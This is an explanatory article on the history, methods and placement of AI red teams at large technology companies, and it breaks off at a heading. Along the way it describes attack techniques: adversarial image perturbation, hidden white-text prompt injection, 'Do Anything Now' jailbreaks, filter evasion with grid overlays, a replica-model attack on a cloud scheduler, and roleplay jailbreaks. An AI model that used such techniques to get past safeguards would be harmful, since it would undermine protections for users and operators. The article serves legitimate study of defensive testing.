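# AI red teams inside large technology companies: history and lessons

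## What an internal AI red team is and where the practice came from

An AI red team is a group that a company authorises to attack its own AI systems to find their weaknesses. Its members act like thieves, vandals or careless customers and report whatever breaks. The blue team defends the system and fixes the weaknesses the red team finds. In an AI company, the blue team can include the researchers who trained the model as well as the engineers who guard the servers. Large developers began to set up red teams around 2018, and CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) lists dedicated teams at Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. Companies also invite or pay outsiders, known as external red teamers, to test their systems.

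### From war games to company networks

The Google paper *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) follows the writer Micah Zenko in tracing the term "red team" to the early 1960s, when the Pentagon used simulations from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to evaluate strategic decisions. The red team represented the Soviet Union, and a blue team representing the United States defended against it. The practice of rehearsing against a thinking opponent is older. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) begins its history with the Prussian army's war games in the early nineteenth century. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, an interview study by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues from two American non-profit groups, adds the Catholic Church's devil's advocates and the "tiger teams" that assessed the reliability of aerospace vehicles.

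The American military did not always use the method well. The chairman of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called the department's record with red teams "mixed at best", and the board's report described the obstacles to using them effectively. After intelligence failures in Iraq, the US Army later created a school at Fort Leavenworth to teach the method. Officers there learn to challenge assumptions and argue the contrary case.

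The computer security field adopted red teaming too. Singh and colleagues recount that in the 1980s, governments and newspapers treated hackers as criminals. During the 1990s, some hackers began to work openly with companies, and in 1998 the US Senate invited members of L0pht, a hacker collective, to testify on the need for stronger security. Many hackers later took jobs as professional red teamers. Fabian and Crisp write that Google's security red team imitates state-backed groups, activists, ordinary criminals and disloyal employees, including the tools each would choose. The exercise also gives defenders practice at detecting and responding to intrusions.

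### How it differs from other tests

Suppose a bank has put a chatbot on its website. A benchmark would score the chatbot's answers to a fixed set of questions, and the bank could compare that score with a rival model's. An auditor would check the system and its paperwork against written requirements, such as keeping logs and having a signed risk assessment. A penetration tester would take an agreed target, such as the server behind the chatbot, look for weaknesses an intruder could exploit, and measure the risk from each.

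A red team would start from a threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, how, through which weakness and with what effect. Here the threat model might describe a fraudster who wants another customer's balance. The team would then try any method that might get it, which could include phoning the help desk. Singh and colleagues distinguish red teaming from penetration testing by this breadth, since a red team examines people and procedures as well as technology. One cybersecurity practitioner, whom they call Will, told them, "My job as a red-teamer was not to attack models." He said his job was to tell the organisation that it needed a risk assessment.

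In practice, people use the term much more loosely. Fabian and Crisp reserve "red teaming" for simulating an attacker who pursues a specific goal from start to finish. They call the search for individual prompts that produce bad output "adversarial testing", and they want product engineers to do it. According to Singh and colleagues, that search is the most common form of what everyone else calls red teaming of generative models. Another of their interviewees said that the security community gets "really salty" when people stretch the term to cover fairness or ethics. The security community's usage is older, but most of the industry now uses the broad sense, which President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, also adopted. In that sense, AI red teaming is adversarial testing of an AI model, or of a product built on one, for both security and safety failures.

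### The altered photograph

Before chatbots, AI red teams were mainly interested in attacks from adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned models. The standard example is a photograph that any person would recognize as a dog but an image classifier labels a cat.

A classifier turns the numbers that encode an image's pixels into a score for each possible label. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or slightly darker would increase the model's error. The "fast gradient sign method", which Fabian and Crisp use in one of their examples, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the harmful direction:

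x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original image and y is its correct label. The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is, ∇ₓL gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss, and ε sets the size of the change. When ε is small, the change looks like faint noise or is invisible, but thousands of tiny shifts that each raise the loss can add up and make the model assign a different label. An attacker without a copy of the model can create the image using a similar model and try it on the target, because such attacks transfer reasonably well between models.

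The alteration can also be physical. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, gives the example of a few pieces of tape that make a self-driving car's software mistake a stop sign for a green light.

### What generative models changed

Such attacks took some mathematics and code, but a language model accepts ordinary sentences, so an attacker needs only words. Fabian and Crisp imagine a mail service that asks a language model whether each incoming message is fraudulent. A fraudster adds a paragraph in white text on a white background, invisible to the reader, which instructs the model to classify the message as legitimate. The model receives the service's instructions and the fraudster's as one run of text and may follow either.

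Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI red team, found that attackers prefer simple methods. In an SC Media column, *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, he reported that his team had searched forums where people trade jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model past its restrictions. The team found none of the character strings that researchers generate by algorithm, but plain-language scripts such as "Do Anything Now" were everywhere. He told CSO Online that his team now considers "a teenager with a potty mouth" as well as hostile states, and that the tools built for earlier models stopped working when GPT-4 arrived.

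Red teams also repeat their tests, because a generative model picks its words partly at random and may refuse a prompt once and give a harmful answer to the same prompt later. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a security company, told CSO Online that an attack might work once in 100 attempts, or ten times, or ninety. The share of attempts that produce the failure sought is called the attack success rate. If that rate is one in 100, a tester who makes ten independent attempts has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure, but at least one of a thousand users who each make one attempt will almost certainly encounter it.

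AI systems can also cause harm without an attacker. In an August 2023 blog post, Microsoft described testing its Bing chatbot for what it might produce in conversations with regular users as well as malicious ones. Security teams had little experience of this. "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users," a practitioner told Singh and colleagues. Another practitioner pointed out that a company that used to filter what its users wrote is now responsible for what its own model writes, which readers may take as the company's voice.

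### Security failures and safety failures

In a security failure, an attacker disrupts a service or gains access, data or control they should not have. Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams* describes how Amanda Minnich of Microsoft's team caused one in a machine learning system run by a Microsoft partner. She had a single block of code to work from. Neither a single image nor several fooled the system, but she gained control of it by replaying a sequence of images in a constant loop.

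In a safety failure, the system produces harmful output or behaviour, with or without an attacker. Microsoft calls these "RAI harms", where RAI stands for responsible AI. In a well-known case that involved no hacking, Air Canada's customer service chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers. A customer relied on the policy, and the airline had to answer for it in a legal dispute.

Whether a failure is one of safety or security depends on the result, so the same technique can cause either. A jailbreak that yields instructions for making a toxin causes a safety failure. Siva Kumar's team has also found jailbreaks that help an attacker delete tables from a database, which is a security failure. In either case, the company may adopt a mitigation, a change to the model, the product or its use that makes the failure rarer or less harmful. Microsoft lists several, including classifiers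 that flag harmful content and rewritten standing instructions to the model. If the failure is serious and the launch is near, it may go to a release gate, a decision point where a named person or body can approve, delay or stop the launch.

### The main programmes

Few companies have said when they founded their AI red teams, so most of the dates below mark the first clear public evidence of a programme. The work may have started earlier.

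- Microsoft: a dedicated team from 2018 or 2019, first for security and later for safety as well.
- Facebook (now Meta): an AI red team by July 2020, when Wired's *Facebook's 'Red Team' Hacks Its Own AI Programs* (2020) appeared.
- OpenAI: expert red teaming of the image generator DALL·E 2, documented in April 2022.
- Anthropic: red teaming of language models by paid crowdworkers, reported in August 2022.
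- Google: fairness testing under the name ProFair by 2022, and a dedicated AI Red Team that the company described in July 2023.
- NVIDIA: a team of security specialists and data scientists by 2023, when it trained outsiders at the Black Hat security conference.

Sources disagree about when Microsoft's team began. Microsoft's August 2023 post gives 2018, as do Siva Kumar's own column and Ray's *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a feature that Microsoft published in July 2024. CSO Online, which interviewed Siva Kumar in 2026, says he launched the team in 2019. The discrepancy may have started at Microsoft, since a translated copy of Ray's feature on the site of ABES, a Brazilian software association, gives 2019 where Microsoft's page now gives 2018. Either Microsoft corrected its text or the copy introduced an error. The exact year matters little except for establishing which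 company came first.

The entries for OpenAI and NVIDIA may be dated too late. In his 2021 conference talk *Practical AI Red Teaming*, Polyakov named both among organisations with AI red teams. But he was speaking for a firm that sells such testing, and his slide gives no evidence for the list.

### Where the evidence comes from

Much of what outsiders know about these teams comes from the companies. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025), for example, has 26 authors, all at Microsoft. Papers like this are the best source for methods and for what a team tests, but a poor source for failures that the company missed or chose to accept, because the employer decides what to publish. In a post about Bing, Microsoft reported that dozens of experts had spent hundreds of hours probing the chatbot before release, and that their findings shaped the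 mitigations. The post doesn't mention any problems that got past the testing, although six months earlier a *New York Times* columnist had published a conversation with the released chatbot that left him, in the words of his headline, "deeply unsettled".

Team leaders also talk to reporters. They know the work firsthand and can be frank about it, but they speak under their own names about a current employer and a team they often built. They also remember dates imperfectly. A few people do most of the talking. Siva Kumar co-wrote the paper by Bullwinkel and colleagues, wrote the SC Media column, and speaks for the team in Tech Brew, Ray's feature, CSO Online and Forbes' *From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers To Break AI Models* (2023). When all of these sources agree on a point about Microsoft, the information may come from him alone.

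Employees who speak to the press anonymously can describe internal disputes that a company would not publicize, and for some events they are the only source. They tend to be biased against the company, because people who lost an argument or resigned over it have more reason to contact a journalist than colleagues who agreed with the decision. Readers usually cannot tell what job an anonymous source held or how much of the dispute the source saw.

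Academic interview studies explain their methods more fully but give less detail. Singh and colleagues conducted 26 interviews and, unless an interviewee asked otherwise, changed names and masked employers, so readers can rarely trace a complaint to a particular company. They recruited practitioners and participants around public red-teaming events, one of which their partner organisation helped to host, and they say they care most about social harms such as stereotyping and misinformation. They therefore probably favour a wide definition of red teaming and a large role for the public. Researchers who want to get closer to the companies may need the companies' help. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024), in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, call the practice "often rendered opaque by non-disclosure agreements", and their co-authors include Siva Kumar and Lama Ahmad, who was then leading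 red teaming at OpenAI.

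## How the first teams justified themselves

A red team earns no revenue, and every weakness it reports makes more work for the people who built the product. Before the team can start, someone with a budget has to agree that it is worth funding anyway. Cristian Canton at Facebook and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar at Microsoft have both described how they got that agreement.

Published research had not won the first teams support. Siva Kumar wrote in SC Media that academics had been warning since 2002 that AI systems lacked security by design. He recalled that when researchers got an image classifier to mistake a panda for a gibbon, people in industry were unconcerned because they didn't think the principle applied to their own systems. His colleague Hyrum Anderson offered a reason in a conference talk covered in Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* (2021).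 He said researchers had written more than 2,000 papers on such attacks within a few years, but security staff were busy with ransomware, phishing and leaked credentials, and could not see how a mislabelled tabby cat was relevant to that work.

### Facebook's nudity filter

Cristian Canton had managed Facebook teams that detected objectionable content, according to his RSA Conference speaker biography. In 2018 he organised a three-day "risk-a-thon", where employees tried to defeat the company's AI systems. Wired reported two years later that participants had found a way to get nude pictures past Facebook's filters, and that the company did not treat the problem as urgent. In early 2019 Instagram users began to exploit the same weakness. Canton then made attacking the company's AI his full-time job.

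The Hustle's *Facebook's plan to crack down on porn* reports that users got past the nudity filter by laying dots or a grid over the skin in their photographs. A filter of this kind learns from examples, so it can miss skin under a grid if few of its training pictures show any, although a person sees through the grid at once. The attacker needs only a photo editor and a few attempts, with no mathematics, copy of the model or knowledge of how it works. When Facebook noticed the dots, users switched to other shapes and patterns. The hate-speech detector could similarly fail on a post that mixed several languages.

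Canton set out how he thought about such problems in a slide deck from his time as head of the red team. Canton Ferrer, in *Abuses and misuses of AI* (the slides use his full surname), estimates risk with a simple product:

AI risk = severity × likelihood

Severity covers financial loss, leaked data, bad publicity, harm to people, and the cost and speed of a repair. Likelihood depends on how easily an attacker could find the weakness, what the attack would cost, and whether anyone has a motive to try it.

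The formula helps explain how a company could see an attack work and still put off the repair. If a hole in the filter would cost a million dollars in extra human review and bad press, a manager who thinks there is a one in fifty chance that users will find it calculates an expected cost of $20,000. A busy engineering team can reasonably leave that for another year. Once users have found the hole, the likelihood is one and the expected cost is the full million. The estimate of likelihood is the weak part of the calculation. By Canton's own criteria, the dots should have scored high on likelihood even in 2018, because they were easy to add and many users wanted to post such pictures.

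His slides also present persuasion as part of the job. His list of an AI red team's tasks includes convincing "stakeholders" (the people with a say over the product) that a worst case matters, and then meeting them regularly. Defences appear on the list only as something for the blue team to build. On the closing slide, he advises teams to develop a strategy for convincing stakeholders that being ready is worthwhile.

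The risk-a-thon became a regular method. The slides describe one for systems that detect deepfakes, fabricated videos in which one person's face replaces another's. Participants could add noise to the video, put make-up, scarves or hats on the person in it, or check whether the detector did worse on people with burns or the skin condition vitiligo. That last test can reveal failures that hurt a group of users even when nobody is attacking the system.

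### Microsoft's cloud service

Microsoft already employed hackers to attack its networks, so when Siva Kumar proposed a separate team for AI, colleagues asked why the company needed one. In SC Media he describes his mandate as using "any means necessary" to make AI systems fail. He told Wired in 2023 that the doubts ended when an early operation showed that one customer of a Microsoft cloud service could degrade it for others. People understood that such an attack would hurt the business.

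In the 2021 talk, Anderson described what was apparently the same operation in more detail. The service let users request a virtual machine or a container (a packaged program that runs separately from other programs on a shared computer). A machine learning model then chose the physical computer to host it.

Customers rarely use everything they reserve, so a cloud company takes the risk of putting more of them on a machine than it could serve if all of them ran at full power. For example, it might put ten customers on a machine with 64 processor cores because a model predicts that each will use six. The expected load is 60 cores, which the machine can handle. But if one customer's request looks ordinary and the program inside it then takes 30 cores, total demand rises to 84 and all ten customers slow down. An attacker who knows which requests the model will underestimate can cause this on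 purpose.

According to Dark Reading, the red team started with valid login credentials, on the assumption that a real attacker could get some by phishing or from an employee who reused a password. With these it found that anyone with internal access could read the model's training data and key parts of the code or process that collected it. That was enough to build what Anderson called a "poor man's" replica of the model. The team could test requests on the replica for as long as it liked, without triggering any monitoring of the real model, until it found some that reliably overloaded a machine. It then logged in through a different account and set up the cloud resources. Programs that used a lot of processing power and memory could then leave too little for the other containers on the same computer.

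The accounts differ on how much of this happened on the live service. In Siva Kumar's version, the team proved the attack on an offline copy, which spared real customers. Anderson also describes an offline copy, but he gives secrecy as the reason, and he then describes the login and the real cloud resources. A record in the public AI Vulnerability Database, AVID (2023), lists both "offline and online evasion examples" and describes an intent to disrupt the service. Most likely, the team found the attack offline and carried out at least some steps on an internal live system, without harming paying customers. None of the accounts reports an outage.

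For a company deciding whether to pay for an AI red team, the most useful thing about the operation may have been that most of it was ordinary. AVID's record describes standard intrusion techniques, such as finding a valid account and copying data out, combined with steps specific to machine learning. A security manager with no interest in machine learning could follow nearly all of it. Anderson drew a similar lesson about internal models, whose owners tend to assume that nobody outside can reach them. He called that assumption "security by obscurity", meaning protection that depends on attackers not knowing how a system works.

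### How far to trust the founders' accounts

In both stories, a loss to the business persuaded people when a description of the risk had not. But Canton had also demonstrated the risk to Facebook, through the risk-a-thon, and the company still didn't hurry. It changed the priority only after the problem appeared with real users on a real product. Microsoft's managers, if Siva Kumar is right, accepted a demonstration before any outsider had attacked. The companies may have responded differently because different people would have suffered. A cloud customer whose software slows down can complain, ask for a refund or leave. A nude photograph that gets past a filter mostly means extra moderation and some embarrassment for the company, at least until many get through.

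Both stories also come from the men who founded the teams. Some outside evidence supports the first half of the pattern, that warnings alone did not work. Fortune (2023) quotes the 2021 final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which found that protecting AI systems had been "an afterthought" with rare exceptions, and that investment in research was inadequate. A 2020 Microsoft survey had found that almost 90 per cent of organisations did not know how to secure their machine learning systems. The commission's report is better evidence than the survey, because Microsoft's team was by then trying to interest the industry in the subject.

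It is harder to check what changed managers' minds. Canton Ferrer and Siva Kumar each report what other people concluded, and each has reason to remember the moment when events proved him right. Siva Kumar also dates the panda and gibbon picture to 2016, while Canton Ferrer's slides credit it to a 2015 conference paper. The error is trivial, but if Siva Kumar is a year off about a famous paper, he could also be wrong about the order in which his colleagues were persuaded. Sources also differ in how they identify the team behind the cloud operation. AVID credits the Microsoft AI Red Team, while Dark Reading credits "Microsoft's internal red team", which could mean the company's older security team or a joint effort. CSO Online reports that the AI Red Team and the older security team are still separate organisations.

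Siva Kumar says that he founded Microsoft's team in 2018 and that its early findings then removed the doubts. Someone must therefore have approved the team on little more than an argument, before the operation that may have persuaded Microsoft to keep it and take it seriously. Canton, too, got three days of his colleagues' time in 2018 before any user had exploited the filter.

Facebook also had reasons unrelated to nude photographs for wanting a red team, since a presidential election was approaching in 2020. The RSA Conference biography says that Meta's AI red team concentrated on weaknesses related to misinformation and election interference, and The Hustle reported in July 2020, four months before the election, that most of the team's work would concern deepfakes. Singh and colleagues observed that when chatbots later reached the public, companies set up internal safety teams while users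 were posting the chatbots' strange and harmful answers on social media, but they do not claim that one development caused the other.

The sample is also skewed because journalists interview people who succeeded in founding red teams, not employees who demonstrated an alarming attack but failed to persuade anyone to start one. The two cases therefore show that a demonstrated loss can help to secure a mandate, but not how often it does.

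### What governments asked for

By 2023 the head of an AI red team could justify its work by pointing to public promises. That July, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven developers, including Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI. Among other things, the companies promised to have both their own staff and outsiders test their systems before release, though they could not be fined for breaking the promise. *Meet the hackers who are trying to make AI go rogue*, a press article from the following month, describes such initiatives as technology companies' attempt to show they could regulate themselves while lawmakers were still debating the rules, with red teaming expected to be a key part of the effort.

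The White House also backed a public red-teaming contest at the DEF CON hacker convention that August. Michigan Public (2023) reported that Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's chief science and technology adviser, toured the contest and tried to manipulate a model herself. Canton was there too. He had once had to persuade his own colleagues of the value of red teaming, and was now head of engineering for responsible AI at Meta. In a submission to Britain's AI Safety Summit later that year, Meta (2023) cited its "significant investments in red teaming" as evidence of how carefully it had tested its Llama 2 model. It said employees, contract workers and outside vendors had probed the model on subjects including human trafficking, criminal planning and unqualified medical advice.

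President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold that few if any models had reached when he signed the order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. CSO Online wrote in June 2026 that the revocation had left the development of standards largely to industry and voluntary frameworks.

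Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must evaluate these models by standardised methods, including documented adversarial tests, and reduce the systemic risks they find.

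The obligation has applied since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August 2026. A fine can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could owe up to €3 billion. A red team can therefore cite the law when it asks for a budget, which Canton and Siva Kumar couldn't do in 2018. But the Act lets a developer use internal testers, external testers or both, so a company could comply without a permanent team by hiring a contractor for each new model. The obligation also concerns the model and its systemic risks, so Article 55 probably wouldn't cover a filter that misses nudity under a grid, or a cloud service that one customer can slow down.

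### Safety as a selling point

The companies also have a commercial reason to keep these teams, because customers hesitate to buy AI systems that might embarrass them. Ian Swanson of the security company Palo Alto Networks told CSO Online that businesses need to test AI for security, safety and perhaps risks to their brand. A supplier can respond to customers' concerns by showing that it has already done such testing.

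Microsoft uses its red team to advertise its expertise. A post on its cloud-business blog tells potential customers that the team has tested more than 100 generative AI products since 2018, and offers practical tips from that work. Siva Kumar wrote in SC Media that if an executive had presented one of Microsoft's Copilot AI assistants on stage, the red team had probably tested it before customers got it. The team has also published its process, its classification of failures and its tools, which also helps companies that cannot afford a team of their own.

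If managers value a red team because it improves the company's reputation with customers, they have reason to publicise the tests that went well and keep quiet about the others. The team's leader, who wants next year's budget, has little reason to object. Fortune reported in 2023 that serious hacks of AI systems, which companies had regularly disclosed a few years earlier, now rarely came to light. The change coincided with AI becoming commercially important.

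Microsoft's treatment of the cloud operation is evidence against the simplest version of this suspicion. Anderson described a weakness in the company's own service at a public conference, and AVID lists it by name. But the story also flatters Microsoft, because its own people found the weakness before any criminal did. Disclosing a failure that the red team missed would show more candour, and Microsoft's post about Bing Chat mentioned none. The Decoder found it odd that Microsoft offered the chatbot as an example of thorough red teaming, because the released version had abused users and Microsoft had to limit its conversations soon after launch.

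Companies can have a better reason for secrecy. If a company publishes a working attack before fixing the system, anyone can use the attack. That risk justifies delaying publication and sometimes leaving out technical details. It is a weaker reason for withholding an overall failure rate, from which an attacker would learn little about how to succeed.

A lawsuit brought by Raúl Torrez, the attorney general of New Mexico, forced Meta to hand over internal documents that included a red-team report on its chatbots dated 6 June 2025. Damon McCoy, a New York University professor who examined the documents as an expert witness, said that the chatbots broke Meta's own content policies almost two thirds of the time. According to Axios' *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots, per its own tests*, the failure rate in the category of child sexual exploitation was 66.8 per cent. The testers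 did their job by finding these failures, and a company that acts on such results has used its red team well. But customers and parents learned the figure only because of the lawsuit.

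## Who does the work and where the team sits in the company

A red team has to get along with the model builders whose work it attacks, because they control its access to unfinished systems and make many of the repairs. But if the team reports to them, its manager may be the same person who promised the launch date. Jen Weedon, who researches red teaming at Columbia University, has said that a team's place on the organisation chart shapes its incentives (Goldman, 2025, *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models*). Large developers have put their red teams in very different parts of the company, and some have since moved them.

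### Beside the security hackers

Microsoft and Google built their AI red teams alongside the hackers they already employed, which gave the new teams contacts who had information about real attackers. A team in a research department would have had to build those contacts from nothing. Before testing a system, Siva Kumar's team at Microsoft collected data from the company's threat intelligence staff, whom he called the "eyes and ears of the internet", and then worked out with Microsoft's other red teams which weaknesses to target (Shrivastava, 2023, *From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers To Break AI*).

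Ray describes the team as separate from the people who build the models. It is also separate from Microsoft's older security red team, although Pete Bryan, the AI team's technical lead, told CSO Online that the two increasingly work together. He expects AI agents, programs that use other software to carry out tasks, to bring the two kinds of red teaming together, because an agent has the ordinary weaknesses of software as well as those of a language model.

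Today the team serves the whole company. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes the team's work as part of a central evaluation service for high-impact systems. Tori Westerhoff, a researcher on the team, says in an interview excerpted in Briefly's *This Microsoft security team stress-tests AI for its worst-case scenarios* that the team sees everything from a single product feature to a frontier model (one of the most capable models of the day). When a trick works on one product, the team's members can therefore try it on others.

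But a central team has limited capacity. Microsoft reports that its AI Red Team ran more than 100 operations in 2025, about one and a half times as many as in 2024. In the twelve months to June 2026, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. The two periods only partly overlap, and one operation may cover several features, but the red team clearly cannot attack everything. It concentrates on new and high-impact technology, and product groups also assess their own work, so a minor feature may be tested only by the people who built it.

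Google has divided AI red teaming among different teams. The slides for *AI red teaming tradecraft*, by Brunner, Fabian and colleagues, list Daniel Fabian as the leader of Google's security, privacy and machine learning red teams. His co-presenter Mikel Rodriguez led a combined red and blue team at DeepMind, the company's AI research laboratory, and had earlier helped lead AI red teams for the US Department of Defense. In Security Boulevard's *Google Launches Red Team to Secure AI Systems Against Attacks* (2023), Fabian says his group fills gaps in its knowledge by using intelligence on attackers from Google's threat analysts, borrowing from the content-abuse testers in the Trust & Safety department, and following DeepMind's research on new attacks.

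This arrangement seems to have lasted. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) presented the AI Red Team in a series about Google's own security. In August, Fabian wrote *The Evolving Role of the Red Team in the Era of Agentic Security* (2026) as head of Google Red Teams and counted the AI team's creation as part of those teams' history. Google thus has testers who know how intruders behave and others who work beside the model researchers. The likely drawback is that the two groups have to coordinate. If a hidden instruction in an email causes a model to leak a customer's files, the weakness concerns both groups, and each may assume that the other is dealing with it.

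### Content, policy and research

Facebook's team grew out of the effort to keep nudity, hate speech and other banned material off the site. Canton had managed teams that built detectors for such material, and he had plenty of attacks to copy from users who tried to get past the filters every day. Someone who has run a filter can find its weak points more easily. But Canton was testing the kind of system his former teams had built, so he was less of an outsider than Siva Kumar. The team's place in the company also favoured work on content problems, and the risk-a-thon attacks that Wired described were ways to get past a filter.

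By 2023 Canton was engineering lead for responsible AI at Meta, although Shrivastava still called him head of Facebook's AI red team. That November, Meta broke up its Responsible AI group and moved most of its members into generative AI product work, according to press reports. Any red teamers who moved with them would have gained access to the models but lost some independence from the product. The red-team report on Meta's chatbots that surfaced in the New Mexico lawsuit shows testing continued until at least June 2025, whichever department was then responsible.

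Anthropic's placement of its Frontier Red Team was the most unusual. In September 2025, Goldman reported, the team had about 15 researchers and belonged to the policy division under co-founder Jack Clark, while the company's other safety and security teams reported to its technical leaders. Those teams included the safeguards team, which trains Anthropic's model Claude to recognise and refuse harmful requests. The Frontier Red Team looked for dangerous abilities in AI models, covering biology, cyberattack and autonomous action. Its leader, Logan Graham, said an ordinary red team protects a company from attackers, while his protects society from the company's products.

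Clark called the placement a "very intentional decision". He wanted evidence that could guide both the company and the public debate, and the team had explicit orders to publish its findings. Anthropic's rules require stricter safeguards as a model approaches certain dangerous abilities, and the team's tests led the company to release Claude Opus 4 with tighter protection against theft of the model and against questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The company described this as a precaution.

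Weedon thought the team's position probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington and showed how talk of safety "doubles as strategy". Clark expected the team's work to lead eventually to a far larger market for AI, though he said that safety was the main motive. A policy department can use a striking discovery about what AI may soon do to persuade lawmakers to take the subject seriously, but it has much less use for an embarrassing discovery about how Claude treats a lonely teenager. The team's members may also look harder for future dangers than for the harms that chatbots already cause, because people who choose to join are, Graham told Goldman, probably more convinced than most of their colleagues that AI will keep getting more capable.

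Anthropic has since moved the team. On 11 March 2026, the company combined the Frontier Red Team with its groups for economic research and societal impacts in the new Anthropic Institute, led by Clark, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). The Public Policy team, which promotes the company's positions on matters such as export controls and energy, now answers to Sarah Heck, according to Anthropic. So the red team no longer shares a department with the people who make the company's case to governments, but it still works under Clark and still has the task of informing the public. It also still offers evidence to decision-makers in policy and national security, according to its own page, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*.

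The position of OpenAI's red team is less clear. The company's policy researchers were involved in its first external red teaming, for DALL·E 2 in 2022. By 2025, Goldman reported, the programme fed into the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling models with dangerous abilities, and sat closer to technical security and research than Anthropic's did. Safety researchers at OpenAI wrote a 2024 paper on automated red teaming, which supports this account. A researcher who breaks a model can help turn the successful attacks into training data within days. However, the same department then helps both to find the fault and to declare it fixed, so it has some incentive to approve its own repair. OpenAI reorganised its safety work again in 2026, so the 2025 description may no longer hold.

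### How Microsoft's staff changed

Siva Kumar told CSO Online about a running joke that everyone in AI red teaming could once have fit into a 14-foot catamaran. The early members at Microsoft were cybersecurity experts who attacked machine learning systems much as they would any other system. They looked mainly for security failures, which people with a security background and some knowledge of machine learning could find.

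Meanwhile, Forough Poursabzi, a member of Microsoft's responsible AI group Aether, was leading researchers from around the company in studying whether generative models could do harm even when no one attacked them, through faults that nobody had noticed in training. Ray writes that the two groups joined forces and added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist. By June 2026 the team included a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist, according to CSO Online.

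Each kind of specialist can judge something that a security engineer cannot. In SC Media, Siva Kumar gives the example of a model that might produce a recipe for turning botulinum toxin into an aerosol. An engineer can get the model to answer but usually can't tell whether the recipe would work. The company may then waste weeks blocking a useless recipe, or release a dangerous model because the engineer wrongly dismissed a recipe that works.

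The psychologist's work concerns people in distress. Siva Kumar mentions users who turn to one of Microsoft's assistants because a pet has died or they feel ill. The assistant could make them feel worse or give bad medical advice without breaking any security rule. To check for this, a tester has to write as a grieving person would, then decide whether the replies would comfort or harm such a person. Siva Kumar admits that the industry has known about security failures for longer than psychological ones, and so handles them better.

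Language specialists deal with failures that an English speaker would miss. A model may refuse a request in English but comply in another language, or use a phrase that only a local reader recognises as an insult. Siva Kumar says his team speaks 17 languages, including Mongolian and Telugu, and that 95 per cent of its members have native proficiency in a language other than English. The team also includes military veterans, former prisoners and people who never finished college. These figures all come from the team's leader, and they don't measure how many failures the newer members have found.

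Relying on one expert per field is also risky. If a team has a single bioweapons specialist, no colleague can easily check that person's judgement, and the work stops when the specialist is ill or leaves. Even 17 languages are a small share of those spoken by users of Microsoft's products. Developers fill such gaps with outsiders, from crowdworkers paid a few dollars a task to professors.

### Crowdworkers and contractors

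The largest groups of testers have usually had the least access. For example, for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic hired 324 people in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where companies post small paid tasks. Workers there earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations.

The crowdworkers produced training data as well as looking for faults. Each worker chatted with a model and tried to make it say something harmful. At every turn the model offered two replies, and the worker chose the more harmful one. Anthropic used these comparisons to train a second model to score replies for harmlessness, and could then use the scores to train the chatbot or filter its answers.

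The crowdworkers produced 38,961 attacks, but about 50 workers accounted for roughly 80 per cent of them, or some 600 conversations each, so the crowd was much less varied than its size suggests. They needed no knowledge of the model's design and worked only through a chat window. In informal testing, Anthropic's researchers found that they could get past one model's safety training by asking it to play a malevolent character, a kind of attack that did not appear in the crowd's data. Crowdworkers are also less reliable at judging whether a step in making a nerve agent is correct than at recognising an insult.

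Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) contrasts earlier crowdworker research with a new programme on national security risks, for which the company had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts. Crowdworkers supply the thousands of examples of ordinary abuse needed for training, while a biologist may need a whole afternoon to decide whether one answer is dangerous.

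Meta red-teamed Llama 2, which it released in July 2023, with a mix of its own employees, contractors and vendors' staff. Touvron and colleagues at Meta report in *Llama 2* (2023) that the group had more than 350 people, with experience in areas such as election fraud, law, civil rights and creative writing. Shrivastava writes that Meta "hired" 350 red teamers that July and puts the internal team at about 20. Her date must refer to publication, since Meta described the finished work that month. If the figure of 20 is right, there were at least 16 other testers for every member of the internal team.

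Meta used the results to train the model further. It then measured progress by how quickly the testers could cause a new failure:

γ = harmful answers obtained ÷ total hours worked by all testers

For the smallest Llama 2 model, γ, the number of failures per tester per hour, fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. Meta treated the fall as a sign that the model had become harder to break. It probably had, but γ also falls if the testers get tired or run out of ideas. Meta also released the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone could download and retrain it. Its testers could try only Meta's own versions, not the ones other people would go on to make.

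Work of this kind can also cause psychological strain, and companies do not assign it evenly.

### Outside experts

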